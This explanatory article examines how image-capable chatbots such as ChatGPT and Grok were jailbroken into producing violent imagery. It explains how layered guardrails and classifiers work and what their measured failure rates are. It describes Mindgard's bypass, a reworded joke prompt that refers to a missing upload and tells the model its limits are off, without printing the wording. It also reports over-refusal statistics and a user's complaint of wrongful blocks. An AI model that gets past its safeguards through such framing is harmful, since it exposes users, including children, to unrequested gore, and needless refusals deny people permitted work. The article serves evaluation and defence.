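# Jailbreaking image-capable chatbots to produce violent content: how guardrail bypasses are found and why they recur

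## What is a jailbreak of an image-capable chatbot, and what counts as violent content?

An image-capable chatbot is a conversational AI product that can create or edit pictures, including uploaded photographs, on request. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok all offer this to the general public. The companies forbid some pictures, including certain violent ones. A guardrail is any measure meant to keep the chatbot from making them, whether it acts on the request, the model or the finished image. A jailbreak, or bypass, is an input that produces a forbidden picture despite the guardrails, and users, academics and security firms keep finding them.

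### From a conversation to a picture

Chatbots make pictures in one of two ways. In the older design, a language model, which handles the conversation, turns the user's request into a written description and passes it to a separate image model. The image model has learned from a very large number of captioned pictures how words correspond to visual patterns. It typically starts from random visual noise and refines it step by step until the result fits the description. DALL·E 3, the image model that OpenAI connected to ChatGPT in 2023, worked this way. The user's own words may never reach the image model, because the language model usually expands them. A five-word request may become a paragraph that specifies the setting, the lighting and the people.

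Many newer systems use one model for both jobs. Developers train it on text and images together, and it produces the picture itself, drawing on the whole conversation, including earlier messages and uploaded photographs. OpenAI moved ChatGPT to this design in 2025 with a model called GPT-4o. Products can add further stages. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, a system card (the safety report a developer publishes alongside a model), describes a "thinking" mode in ChatGPT's current image system that uses reasoning and tools to improve the final picture.

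Under both designs, the request leaves most of the picture open and the system fills in the rest, so it can produce a violent picture when nobody asked for one. For example, someone who asks for a street at night hasn't specified who is in it or what is happening to them.

### Jailbreaks, permitted violence and accidents

In a jailbreak, someone has found an input that gets a chatbot to produce forbidden content and can use it on purpose. OpenAI and Google both allow some violent pictures, so a chatbot that produces one of those is working as intended. If a forbidden picture appears after an ordinary request from a user who wasn't thinking about the guardrails, that is an accidental failure rather than a jailbreak.

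An accident can become a jailbreak, though, once the user knows what a prompt will produce. Graphic Online's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, a reprint of a BBC report, describes how the British security firm Mindgard slightly altered an instruction that people were sharing as a joke. The altered text named no violent subject, but ChatGPT responded with gory pictures. Anyone who pasted it in expecting a joke would have got those pictures by accident. Mindgard's use of it was a jailbreak because the firm knew what would come back, although the text and the weakness it exposed are the same in both cases.

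Mindgard's business is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system break its rules in order to find and report weaknesses. AI companies also commission red-teaming of their own products. Red-teamers tested Sora, OpenAI's video generator, for violence, gore and other forbidden content, and OpenAI's *Sora System Card* records that they used both straightforward and adversarial prompts. Using both is sensible because it shows what an unsuspecting user might run into as well as what a determined user can get.

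### What the companies forbid

The main text for ChatGPT is OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI groups disallowed content by how far context can justify an exception. Sexual content involving minors is prohibited in all circumstances. Detailed instructions for making weapons are prohibited even for historical or educational purposes. Gore and erotica are in the most lenient group. The models should not produce "extreme gore" except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or other contexts where such material is appropriate. This rule covers text, audio and images. It does not define how much blood makes gore extreme, and both of its worked examples are about sex.

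The first version of the document, from May 2024, had a general rule against "not safe for work" content, which appears in the outline in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*. Many users and developers responded by asking for a "grown-up mode", and OpenAI has since written that it is exploring how to allow erotica and gore in age-appropriate contexts. The company may yet loosen the rule, but it does not seem to have done so. The BBC quoted the gore sentence in 2026 as OpenAI's latest wording, and the summary of the August 2026 update in *Model Release Notes* mentions no change to it. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls the document partly a target and says it does not claim that its models already meet it perfectly.

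Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* rule out "sensational, shocking, or gratuitous violence, whether real or fictional", such as excessive blood, gore or injuries, and gratuitous violence against animals. Whether violence is "gratuitous" or "excessive" depends partly on its purpose, so the rule already implies some exceptions. Google adds that it considers context, including educational, documentary, artistic and scientific uses. It also acknowledges that Gemini may sometimes produce content that breaks the guidelines, especially in response to challenging prompts.

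Those guidelines cover what Gemini should show. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers what people may do with it, and forbids content that facilitates or incites violence or helps violent extremism. OpenAI also restricts both. In addition to the gore rule, its models must not praise or aid extremist agendas that promote violence, and in *Our commitment to community safety* the company claims a zero-tolerance policy towards people who use its tools to assist in committing violence. An image can break a rule about depiction without breaking one about purpose, and vice versa. For example, a recruitment poster for an armed extremist group can break a rule about purpose even if it shows no blood.

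Grok's maker has rules about what people may use Grok for, but almost none about depicting violence. The company now publishes its policies as SpaceXSI, though press reports also call it xAI or SpaceXAI. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since August 14, forbids users to critically harm human life or promote doing so, to engage in animal cruelty, or to support terrorism. It has no rule on gore. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) warns users that Grok may respond with dialogue that involves violence, depending on the features they choose and the language they type. The warning does not mention pictures. An earlier version of xAI's *Terms of Service* introduced the same warning by saying that output might not be "appropriate for all ages", while the current text uses the vaguer phrase "inappropriate for a particular context". People who use Grok inside the social network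 X agree to X's terms instead.

A very bloody picture of an invented person, made for no particular reason, breaks OpenAI's and Google's rules, but it is hard to find a SpaceXSI rule that it breaks. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026) compared the terms of five AI providers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, as they stood in November 2025, and found that the restrictions varied substantially in how strict and specific they were. Grok does have guardrails against such bloody pictures. Mindgard had got a prompt to work, but Grok repeatedly refused when journalists tried the same prompt for Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*. Because the published policy and the product's behaviour differ, anyone who calls a violent Grok picture a "violation" has to specify which of them it violates.

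All three companies forbid bypassing their guardrails. SpaceXSI explicitly bans jailbreaking, except by its official red team and people with its written consent. Google forbids circumventing safety filters. An independent researcher who tests a chatbot's guardrails without permission may therefore break the company's terms. Muir and colleagues identify security research as one of the fields for which the terms create particular complications.

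### Why violence is harder to define than nudity

A reviewer, human or automated, has less to start from when judging violence than when judging nudity, because the same injury can be proper in one picture and forbidden in another. With nudity, the reviewer can begin with what is visible on the body, although medical drawings and classical paintings are still hard cases. Companies' rules reflect this difference. SpaceXSI has no rule on gore but has a quite concrete one against undressing real people in pictures. When OpenAI prepared the training pictures for DALL·E 3, it loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent imagery and relied on narrower filters for important sub-categories. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* gives graphic sexualization and hateful imagery as examples of these sub-categories.

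A history teacher might ask for a realistic, photograph-like scene of a First World War battlefield with dead soldiers. OpenAI's exception for historical contexts covers this request, and so do the educational uses that Google weighs, since a battlefield without casualties would teach the class something false. But if someone posted the same picture online as news from a current war, it would mislead people, and a request to make it for that purpose could fall under Google's separate rule against inaccurate news about ongoing violence.

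A designer who wants a poster for a horror film has a weaker but still good claim to an exception. Google's guidelines explicitly cover fictional violence, so being fictional doesn't exempt the poster by itself. The word "shocking" isn't much help as a test either, since horror is meant to shock. The request therefore depends on the artistic exception, and somebody has to judge how much blood is excessive. Guardrails can be too strict here and block requests that the rules allow, which is called over-refusal. In *Fictional Horror Creature Creations*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a horror artist complains that ChatGPT sometimes blocked requests for invented monsters as violent even when the description contained no graphic violence. This is one user's unverified account, but any system that has to guess at context will make some mistakes of this kind.

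The realistic picture of a murder victim, requested with no stated purpose, may well show less blood than the battlefield. But because the request mentions no lesson or film, Google's "gratuitous" fits the picture rather well, and OpenAI's exceptions don't apply. If the victim has no visible injuries, however, the picture contains no gore and OpenAI's rule wouldn't cover it, although many people would find it more disturbing than the poster.

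These three requests differ mostly in things the picture doesn't show, namely who wants it, for what, and where it will appear. A chatbot has only the conversation to go on, so it cannot check whether the teacher is a teacher. OpenAI instructs its models to assume the best of a user when a request is ambiguous. In a note to its rule on political persuasion, the company acknowledges that users can misrepresent themselves, since anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they want to influence.

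Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told the BBC that models "do not understand context". That seems too strong, since OpenAI's exceptions would be pointless if a model could not tell a history lesson from a request with no stated purpose at all. But it is much easier for a model to tell these requests apart by their wording than to know whether a stated purpose is honest, and the rules on violence depend on both.

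Companies also set different limits on violent content for different products. Google's *Shocking content* policy, which applies to publishers' web pages and not to Gemini, classifies images of shootings and explosions as shocking. It exempts most such imagery from video games, but some content, including torture, still counts. A chatbot's guardrail has no label identifying an image as video game content unless the user provides one.

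### Who may be harmed

People who get a violent picture without asking for one have the plainest complaint. Someone who tries an instruction that friends are sharing hasn't chosen to see gore, unlike someone who searches for it. The Mindgard prompt was worrying for this reason. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, called it "a perfectly innocent-looking instruction".

Some of these users are children. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation and abuse* says that nobody may use its services to expose minors to graphic violent content. In *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17, including that ChatGPT should refuse to join them in violent role-play. SpaceXSI admits users from 13 with a parent's permission, but *Grok by xAI*, a rating by Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews technology for families,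 found that Grok required only a self-reported date of birth. In a longer assessment, Common Sense Media (2026) reported sexually violent language from Grok even with its "Kids Mode" switched on. This is only indirect evidence about images, but it gives little reason to expect Kids Mode to stop a violent one.

A chatbot's images can harm the people they depict, even if those people never use the chatbot. The documented cases of this harm are sexual. In January 2026 xAI stopped Grok from creating sexualised images of real people after widespread criticism that the tool was victimising women and children, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Garraghan told Axios that the technique behind the violent pictures could also produce deepfakes, which are convincing fake images of a real person. This was a prediction, and his company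 sells this kind of testing. Still, a system that can put a real face into one forbidden picture can presumably put it into another, and a realistic image of a named person as the victim of a killing could be used as a threat or as false news.

Testers are the easiest group to forget. Somebody has to look at the pictures to decide whether they break a rule, and software cannot do all of this work for violent content because so much depends on judgement. Jim Nightingale, the Mindgard researcher who uncovered the problem in ChatGPT, said the images left him "shaken, and in tears".

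## What stands between a request and a violent image?

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for a realistic, bloody picture of a murder victim and gives no reason. OpenAI's rule on gore forbids the picture, and the company has several chances to stop it. The chat model may decline. If it doesn't, a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories such as permitted and forbidden) checks the request before the image model starts drawing. The image model may then draw something milder than the user wanted. The finished picture is also checked, and OpenAI can still act against the user's account later.

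OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes most of these layers and reports the company's own test results. Images 2.5 came out in September 2026, but ChatGPT has since moved to a newer version, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate card for that version, so the September results describe the previous one. The layers seem to change more slowly than the models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) described much the same arrangement in March 2025, when the company first let GPT-4o generate images.

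### The chat model

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline forbidden requests. After a model has learned to write, its developer trains it further on examples of good responses, which for some kinds of request are refusals. In ChatGPT, the chat model has to call the image generator as a tool, so it can prevent an image by replying only with text.

The chat model has access to the whole conversation, including any reason the user has given, so it is the layer best placed to distinguish the murder victim from a history teacher's battlefield. But it can't verify that reason, and it has to decide before the image exists.

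In 2025, OpenAI measured how this layer affects both rule-breaking images and over-refusal, the wrongful refusal of requests. Outside red-teamers held thousands of adversarial conversations with the system, and the company turned these into an automated test, which it ran with and without the chat model's refusals. The test included 1,266 examples about violent, abusive or hateful imagery, which OpenAI counted together. With only the checks on prompts and finished pictures, 8.6% of the results broke the rules. Adding the chat model's refusals cut this by a bit less than half, to 4.8%, but more than doubled over-refusal, from 8.3% to 20.5%. The tradeoff was worse on 1,627 conversations that OpenAI generated automatically, where failures fell only from 4.1% to 3.2% while over-refusal rose from 11.1% to 17.9%.

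Red-teamers write requests close to the limit of what is allowed, so most users will have fewer than one in five permitted requests refused. On a separate set of prompts that covered all of OpenAI's safety categories and was meant to reflect real use, over-refusal was only 0.7%. But 6.8% of results on that set broke the rules, compared with 2.9% on the full red-team set. OpenAI doesn't explain why the rate was higher on the more ordinary prompts. People who work with violent subjects, such as horror artists, probably get results closer to the red-teamers' than to the average user's.

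### The prompt filter

If the chat model passes the request on, a prompt filter checks its text. OpenAI described this filter as a set of text classifiers for Images 2.0, but the card for the next version, Images 2.5, describes policy checks based on a large language model. This suggests that a model now compares the request with a written policy, whereas a conventional classifier would score it based on labelled examples. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, then checks all the text and images going into the image generator.

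Images 2.5 also checks an uploaded picture and the editing instruction together, which is necessary because each can be acceptable on its own. A portrait of a colleague is harmless, and an instruction to add injuries might suit a film still, but applying that instruction to the portrait would show a real person as the victim of an attack.

The request for a murder victim is easy for a prompt filter to catch because the user has said what the picture should contain. Mindgard's altered instruction would have given a filter much less to detect, because the violence was left for the image model to add.

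A prompt filter takes less computation than generating an image, and the user gets an answer sooner. But it blocks some requests that would have produced harmless images, and nobody finds out because those images are never generated.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) shows how much this kind of checking can catch. The company generated 3,112 pictures from prompts designed to break its rules in all categories, not only violence. An automated grader, using the consensus of ten separate judgements, judged 685 of them forbidden. OpenAI then worked out which of these each layer would have stopped. The prompt layer flagged the requests behind 529, or 77.2%. In thinking mode it flagged only 222 of 464, or 47.8%, probably because thinking mode had already dealt with the more obvious requests and left the filter with less obviously worded ones.

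### The image model's own training

A developer can also train the system so that it tends not to draw forbidden things even when a request passes every earlier check. One way to try this is to remove violent pictures from the training data. OpenAI uses classifiers to reduce harmful material in the data for Images 2.5, although the only example it gives is sexual content.

Another safeguard is to train the system to answer a forbidden request with an acceptable picture. A request for a picture of a murder victim might then produce one of a detective outside a house. OpenAI trained the thinking mode of Images 2.0 to do this, and 6.7% of its pictures in the adversarial test broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode.

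Very little of that apparently large gain in safety remained at the end of the process. The later checks missed 12.5% of the forbidden pictures from thinking mode but only 3.9% of those from the standard mode, so about 0.8% of all pictures in thinking mode were forbidden and undetected, compared with 0.9% in the standard mode. The training seems to have removed mostly pictures that the filters would have caught anyway.

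Training changes what the model is likely to draw, but it doesn't allow or block particular requests. Image generation is partly random, so the same words can produce a mild picture once and a bloody one the next time. The drawbacks for users are also harder to notice than a refusal. A designer who asks for a permitted horror poster and gets a tame one can't tell whether a guardrail softened it or the model drew it badly. A test that counts only refusals would record that poster as a success.

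### The output classifier

ChatGPT's output classifier, the same safety reasoning model that checks the inputs, examines the finished picture before the user sees it. It can therefore catch violence that the user did not mention in the request.

The output classifier can also check an image's style, which matters under OpenAI's rules. In the 2025 addendum, OpenAI generally allowed violence in artistic, creative or fictional contexts, and aimed to stop photorealistic, graphic violence "in certain contexts". A filter that checks only the text might not predict whether a fight scene would come out as a cartoon or as something like a press photograph. The output classifier still can't detect where the user will post the picture.

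In the Images 2.0 test, the output layer caught more forbidden pictures than the prompt layer did. It caught 598 of 685 (87.3%) in standard mode and 357 of 464 (76.9%) in thinking mode. Both layers are worth having, since together they missed 27 pictures in standard mode, while the output layer alone would have missed 87 and the prompt layer alone 156.

It is also the more expensive of the two, because the company has already paid to generate any picture it throws away. The user has already waited for that picture too, and delay matters commercially. Mediasat reports that the faster version of Images 2.6 can produce a picture in as little as six seconds, so even a two-second check would add a third to that wait.

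### Monitoring after the picture

Later monitoring can detect patterns across multiple requests. One rejected request for an image of a murder victim is weak evidence of misuse, since the user may be a novelist. Forty reworded attempts in an evening look more like a search for a jailbreak, although a novelist who kept getting refused might produce the same record.

OpenAI now monitors activity and enforces its policies more broadly, both while people use the product and afterwards. Its clearest description of account enforcement concerns biological misuse, where it combines automated systems with human reviewers and suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern of misuse. The card doesn't describe an equivalent process for gore, so it is unclear whether repeated violent requests would lead to a suspension, or how many it would take.

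By this stage the user may already have saved or shared the picture. Monitoring can prevent the next one and give the company examples for improving its filters. It also means software, and sometimes people, review users' conversations. A mistaken suspension is much worse for the user than a mistaken block.

OpenAI learns of some harm only if a victim reports it. In 2025 it acknowledged that users might bully someone with a picture whose meaning only the target would recognise, and it pointed people to its help centre. OpenAI also attaches information about a picture's origin to the file and embeds an invisible watermark. These measures may help someone establish that a supposed war photograph came from ChatGPT, but they don't block violent pictures.

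### OpenAI's results on violence

OpenAI tested the whole Images 2.5 system with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. Each attempt ended in a safe picture, a block, or a forbidden picture that the user would have seen. The company tested both versions of the model, Sunburst and Flare, and compared them with Images 2.0.

| Category and model | Safe picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown |
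|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and gore: 2.5 Sunburst | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Violence and gore: 2.5 Flare | 85.9% | 12.2% | 1.93% |
| Violence and gore: 2.0 | 81.6% | 16.5% | 1.93% |
| Sexual content: 2.5 Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Sexual content: 2.5 Flare | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% |
| Sexual content: 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |

Sunburst seems to let through a third as many forbidden violent pictures as Flare, but this difference probably rests on only a few pictures. The smallest test that could produce these percentages has 467 prompts, with three forbidden pictures from Sunburst and nine from each of the other models. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the 2.5 models and Images 2.0 in how often forbidden pictures got through in any category, including violence.

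Blocks stopped most of the sexual prompts, but more than four in five of the violent ones produced a picture that OpenAI's grader rated safe. The models may be softening the violence, or many of the pictures may have been violent but permitted, since the rule on gore is lenient. The published figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

The filters seem to recognise forbidden sexual pictures more reliably than violent ones. If every block stopped a forbidden picture, Flare's filters caught about 99% of the forbidden sexual pictures and 86% of the violent ones, while Sunburst's caught about 99% and 96%. These are rough estimates, because some blocked requests would have produced harmless pictures.

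The 2025 results are consistent with this. In the red-teamers' test, with every layer on, OpenAI recorded failures in 2.1% of cases for erotic content and 4.8% for violent, abusive or hateful imagery. Over-refusal rates were 11.6% and 20.5%, respectively. The violent category did worse on both measures, as one would expect if permitted and forbidden violence are harder to tell apart. Greater leniency about violence alone should have led to more failures but fewer wrongful refusals. However, the red-teamers may have written harder prompts about violence, and the category includes hateful symbols and bullying, so this isn't a clean comparison of gore with nudity.

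All of these figures come from OpenAI, which wrote the rules, chose the prompts and ran the automated grader. It warns that the grader's labels may contain errors. If the grader and the output classifier miss the same kinds of forbidden picture, those pictures count as safe. The results also depend on the choice of prompts. OpenAI's April test of Images 2.0 put forbidden and undetected pictures at 0.9% in the standard mode, while its September test put the figure for Images 2.0 at 1.64%. OpenAI notes that neither figure measures how often violent pictures appear in ordinary use.

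The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 also give no over-refusal rate. Every prompt in their main safety tests was an attempt to get something forbidden, so a system that blocked every request would have scored perfectly. Without a matching test on permitted requests, the newer cards don't show whether ChatGPT has become less likely to refuse a history teacher's request for a battlefield image.

### What Google publishes

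Google uses similar protections but publishes much less about how well they work. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), a model card from June, lists training-data filtering, further training on feedback from people and automated critics, and safety filters in the product. It doesn't describe what each filter examines or in what order they run.

The card gives detailed scores for picture quality but no figures for how often the model produces forbidden images or refuses acceptable requests. The same is true of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) and *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025). All three list the main kinds of content that Google's safety policies aim to prevent. The lists include content that encourages violence against people but not gore, which the Gemini app's guidelines do include.

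Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, which covers the model underneath Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, gives some safety figures for text answers, including answers about uploaded images. It reports them only as changes from the previous model. For unjustified refusals, the change is −10.4%, with no starting rate. These figures don't show how often Gemini refuses a request for a permitted picture, or whether it is stricter than ChatGPT about violence.

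### How much protection several layers give

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of forbidden requests. If their misses are independent, so that a request that gets past one layer is no more likely to get past the next, then 10% of 10% of 10%, or 0.1%, get past all three. If all three layers miss the same requests, 10% get through, a hundred times as many, because the second and third layers catch nothing that the first missed.

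OpenAI's Images 2.0 test allows a check of this for two layers. The prompt layer missed 22.8% of the forbidden pictures and the output layer missed 12.7%. If the misses were independent, 2.9% would have got through both layers, or about 20 of the 685 pictures. In the test, 27 got through, or 3.9%. In thinking mode, 12.0% would have got through if the misses were independent, and 12.5% did. The misses overlapped somewhat more than chance would produce, but the layers were far from duplicating each other.

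This is fairly good news for OpenAI, with two reservations. The test pooled every category, so the overlap for violence alone could be larger. It also measured an average over a fixed set of prompts, whereas a determined user keeps trying until one input gets past every layer, and can then use it again. Even layers that are independent on average let some inputs through.

Layers that make different mistakes catch more forbidden pictures, but they also block more permitted ones unless each layer is very accurate. Suppose each of the three layers wrongly blocks 1% of permitted requests. Together they block almost 3% if their mistakes are independent, but only 1% if they all make the same mistakes.

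### Small error rates and large numbers

The number of people affected depends on how many images a service produces and what share of them is forbidden. If a service produces 10 million images a day and 1 in 10,000 is forbidden, a classifier that catches 95% of the 1,000 forbidden images misses 50. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the permitted images, it blocks about 100,000 of them. Although both rates sound accurate, fewer than 1 in 100 of the blocked images is actually forbidden.

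These rates are invented, but 10 million images is a small number for a large service. According to OpenAI's count, reported by Mediasat, people create 4 billion images a week with its tools, or about 570 million a day. At the same rates, the classifier would miss roughly 2,900 forbidden images a day and block 5.7 million permitted ones.

A company can change this balance by moving the threshold, which is the score at which the classifier blocks a picture. Suppose the service with 10 million images raises its threshold. Wrongful flags might fall to 0.1% and the catch rate to 80%. The service would then block about 10,000 permitted images and miss 200 forbidden ones. Moving the threshold doesn't make the classifier better at telling permitted images from forbidden ones. To separate them more accurately, the company needs a better classifier or a slower second check on the images the first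 one flags.

OpenAI made this kind of choice openly in 2025 with a different classifier, which estimated whether an uploaded photograph showed a child. The company tuned it to label doubtful cases as children. In a test on almost 4,000 images, it recognised 97% of the photorealistic children, but one in five of the images it labelled as children showed something else. At the time, OpenAI didn't allow edits to photographs of children, so some adults presumably couldn't edit pictures of themselves. Most people would accept that inconvenience to protect children. The same caution about violence is harder to justify, because OpenAI's own rules allow many of the pictures it would block.

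## What did researchers find in ChatGPT and Grok in 2026?

OpenAI wrote the prompts in its published tests specifically to produce forbidden pictures. In May 2026, Mindgard instead started with a joke that people were sharing online. An altered version of the joke worked on ChatGPT, and in June Mindgard found that it also worked on Grok.

### From a joke to a news story

As a joke, users asked ChatGPT to work on a picture they hadn't uploaded. ChatGPT often invented one, and people posted the odd and sometimes frightening results on X. According to Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, the firm tested the joke in early May. By changing "just a word or two", its researchers got realistic scenes of torture and sexual abuse instead of creepy pictures.

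Mindgard reported this to OpenAI the same month and received an automated reply. The BBC published the story on 18 June and withheld the prompt's wording. Its journalists had looked at some of the pictures, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S\*\* Crime Scene' Images*, and Peter Garraghan of Mindgard described them as "very gruesome".

OpenAI said it had investigated and added safeguards against prompts of this kind. The Indian Express reported that the company was also working to make ChatGPT ask for the missing picture. Mindgard said the prompt still worked with small changes. In mid-July, Mindgard was still waiting for what it called "a satisfactory fix" and suspected that OpenAI had only added a simple classifier. This was a guess, since OpenAI hasn't published how the patch works.

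The planned change looks more promising than the added safeguards because a chatbot that asks for the missing picture doesn't have to judge whether anything is too violent. It would stop both the harmless joke and the jailbreak. The risk of over-refusal is also small, since someone who forgot to attach a photograph would want to know. But the change wouldn't help with other requests that leave the subject open.

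A few months earlier, Mindgard had found a way to get sexualised pictures of real and invented people from ChatGPT. According to its *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026), the firm found the bypass on 1 January, told OpenAI on 28 January and published its findings on 19 February. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Mindgard adjusted the prompt and kept getting troubling pictures. The earlier case involved sexual content, so it isn't further evidence about gore, but it makes Mindgard's claim about the second patch easier to believe.

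### How the request got past the checks

Mindgard's request referred to a picture without naming anything in it, which gave the prompt filter very little to check. The filter for uploaded images had nothing to check because Mindgard didn't upload one.

The chat model was better placed to stop the request, because it only had to detect that the conversation contained no image, not that the request was violent. It passed the request on anyway, and the image model had to supply its own subject, setting and style.

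Malwarebytes points out that neither OpenAI's text classifiers nor its check on finished images stopped the modified prompt. The output check's failure is harder to explain, since a vague request shouldn't affect a check on the finished image. The check could have been running and still missed the pictures, because in OpenAI's April test of Images 2.0, the output check on its own missed about one in eight forbidden pictures in standard mode. Mindgard's pictures could be ordinary misses, or they could be of a kind that the classifier is unusually bad at recognising. Telling which would require knowing how many pictures the classifier blocked while Mindgard was testing.

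### Which model made the pictures

The pictures that the BBC reviewed came from ChatGPT running GPT-5.4, which wasn't the latest version because GPT-5.5 was already out. The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026) incorrectly called GPT-5.4 the latest version, while a Ukrainian report, InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026), called it the second most recent public version. The BBC's examples therefore don't show whether OpenAI's newest chat model had the same weakness in June.

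GPT-5.4 is also only the chat model. OpenAI released a new image model, ChatGPT Images 2.0, on 21 April. Mindgard tested the joke a few weeks later at most, so Images 2.0 probably drew the pictures. The label "GPT-5.4" doesn't show whether the image system was in its thinking mode, in which it draws fewer forbidden pictures.

The claim "GPT-5.4 generates gore" therefore combines three failures. The chat model acted on a request that made no sense without an upload, the image model produced violent content in place of the missing upload, and the checks failed to block the picture. A newer chat model might fix the first failure but not the other two.

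One test suggests that ChatGPT's behaviour already varied before the BBC's story. On 8 June Android Authority, a technology news site, published its own test of the original joke. ChatGPT told the writer that no image was attached, and didn't change its answer when the writer insisted otherwise. Ten days later, OpenAI said it was working towards this behaviour. The writer may have had a different chat model or an early version of a patch, or may have been lucky. The site found another way to make ChatGPT invent pictures, some of them disgusting, so the refusal didn't mean that the underlying weakness had gone.

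### The same weakness in Grok

On 11 June, a week before the BBC's story, Mindgard found that the prompt worked on Grok. It wrote to the company's safety address the next day, received an automated response, and published its findings on 14 July. Mindgard says the prompt and its variations also work on "a variety of other models", but the July post gives details only for Grok and ChatGPT.

Axios reported that Grok had produced images of nude women or bloody body parts with little or no instruction. Its journalists read the prompt and saw a video of it working the previous weekend, but Grok refused whenever they tried it. Mindgard said repeated attempts can eventually succeed. The company behind Grok didn't respond to Axios' request for comment.

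Mindgard found Grok's pictures less disturbing than ChatGPT's. It compared Grok's violent pictures to adult horror films and ChatGPT's to forensic photographs, and it drew a similar contrast between their sexual pictures. The finding is a little surprising because Grok has the worse reputation for sexual imagery.

The difference in style also makes Mindgard's case on violence stronger against ChatGPT than against Grok. A stylised horror picture could fall within OpenAI's exception for artistic work in the right context, and it breaks no rule that Grok's maker has published. A realistic picture of a murdered woman, with no stated reason for making it, is close to a central example of what OpenAI says it wants to prevent.

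### What has changed since July

OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, published on 8 September, doesn't mention the missing-upload problem. This is only weak evidence that the problem remained, because the card is about image generation and the natural place to fix the problem is the chat model.

Two of the changes are relevant to Mindgard's finding. The April card described the safety reasoning model as trained to reason about content policies, and the September card adds "prompt intent". A checker that considers intent is more likely to catch a request that hints at something without naming it. The other change, the combined check of uploads and editing instructions, can't compare the two when the user uploads nothing.

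The closest test in the card is of a miscellaneous category that includes jailbreak attempts. Forbidden pictures reached the user in 1.64% of cases with Sunburst and 1.53% with Flare, compared with 2.08% for Images 2.0. None of these differences is statistically significant. The category also covers religious figures and compromising pictures of real people, so the result for jailbreaks alone could be quite different. OpenAI doesn't say whether any of its test prompts refer to a missing picture.

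### How good the evidence is

There is good reason to believe that ChatGPT produced the pictures. The BBC saw some of them. OpenAI would have had reason to deny a false report, but it added safeguards and acknowledged that prompts referring to a missing image were part of the problem.

The evidence about Grok is weaker because it comes from Mindgard alone. Grok's few refusals when Axios tried the prompt cast some doubt on Mindgard's description of it as "almost a skeleton key", but they can't show that it never works. Grok's maker might also have blocked the prompt between the video and the journalists' attempts, though the company has confirmed nothing.

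Mindgard doesn't seem to have published a success rate for either chatbot. A single genuine picture is enough to show that the guardrails can fail, but the claim that they fail easily depends on the rate. At the 0.9% failure rate that OpenAI measured for standard mode in April, someone who made 300 attempts would expect two or three forbidden pictures even if the guardrails were working normally. Mindgard's finding adds little to OpenAI's figures if it took that many attempts, but if it took only a handful, the prompt defeated the system in a way that OpenAI's test didn't cover.

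Mindgard's Jim Nightingale wrote that ChatGPT's content filters "completely fell away", which suggests a high success rate but is an impression rather than a count. Malwarebytes cites a test of Grok by reporters in which 45 of 55 prompts (82%) produced sexualised pictures. In a second round five days later, 29 of 43 (67%) did. These figures don't show how often Mindgard's prompt works, because they come from a different kind of request, for sexual content.

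Mindgard also makes money from this kind of testing, which gives it a reason to choose its worst pictures and most dramatic words. The July post lists the need for independent red-teaming among its main lessons and offers readers a checklist for managing AI risk. I would be surprised if the firm had invented the finding, given OpenAI's response, but I trust its dates more than its descriptions.

### Did ChatGPT choose the violence?

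Mindgard says that ChatGPT produced the objectionable content "of its own volition" in response to an open-ended prompt, but acknowledges in the same sentence that it had told the model the guardrails were off. Malwarebytes reports that the altered wording also misled the model about what kind of picture was missing.

A sceptic can reasonably object that the prompt invited this output. If a client told a human illustrator that the usual limits didn't apply, and hinted that the job was unpleasant, the illustrator would be unlikely to draw something harmless. On this view, the output followed from the prompt's implied request and wasn't spontaneous. Mindgard uses "voluntarily" just as loosely elsewhere in the post, for advice on illegal activities that Grok gave after researchers had extracted its hidden instructions.

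Mindgard's defenders can answer that a request for something unrestricted doesn't specify violence. Nudes, political satire or ugly but harmless nonsense would also have satisfied it, but ChatGPT produced a picture of a dead woman, which the user hadn't asked for. OpenAI's rule on gore also has no exception for users who claim that the rules are off, so ChatGPT should have declined even if it read the hint correctly.

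Mindgard has good grounds for saying that it never named the violent subject. But the phrase "of its own volition" suggests that the model would have produced violent images without encouragement, and a test with an altered prompt can't establish that. A fair test would run the neutral and altered prompts many times each and compare how many violent images each produced.

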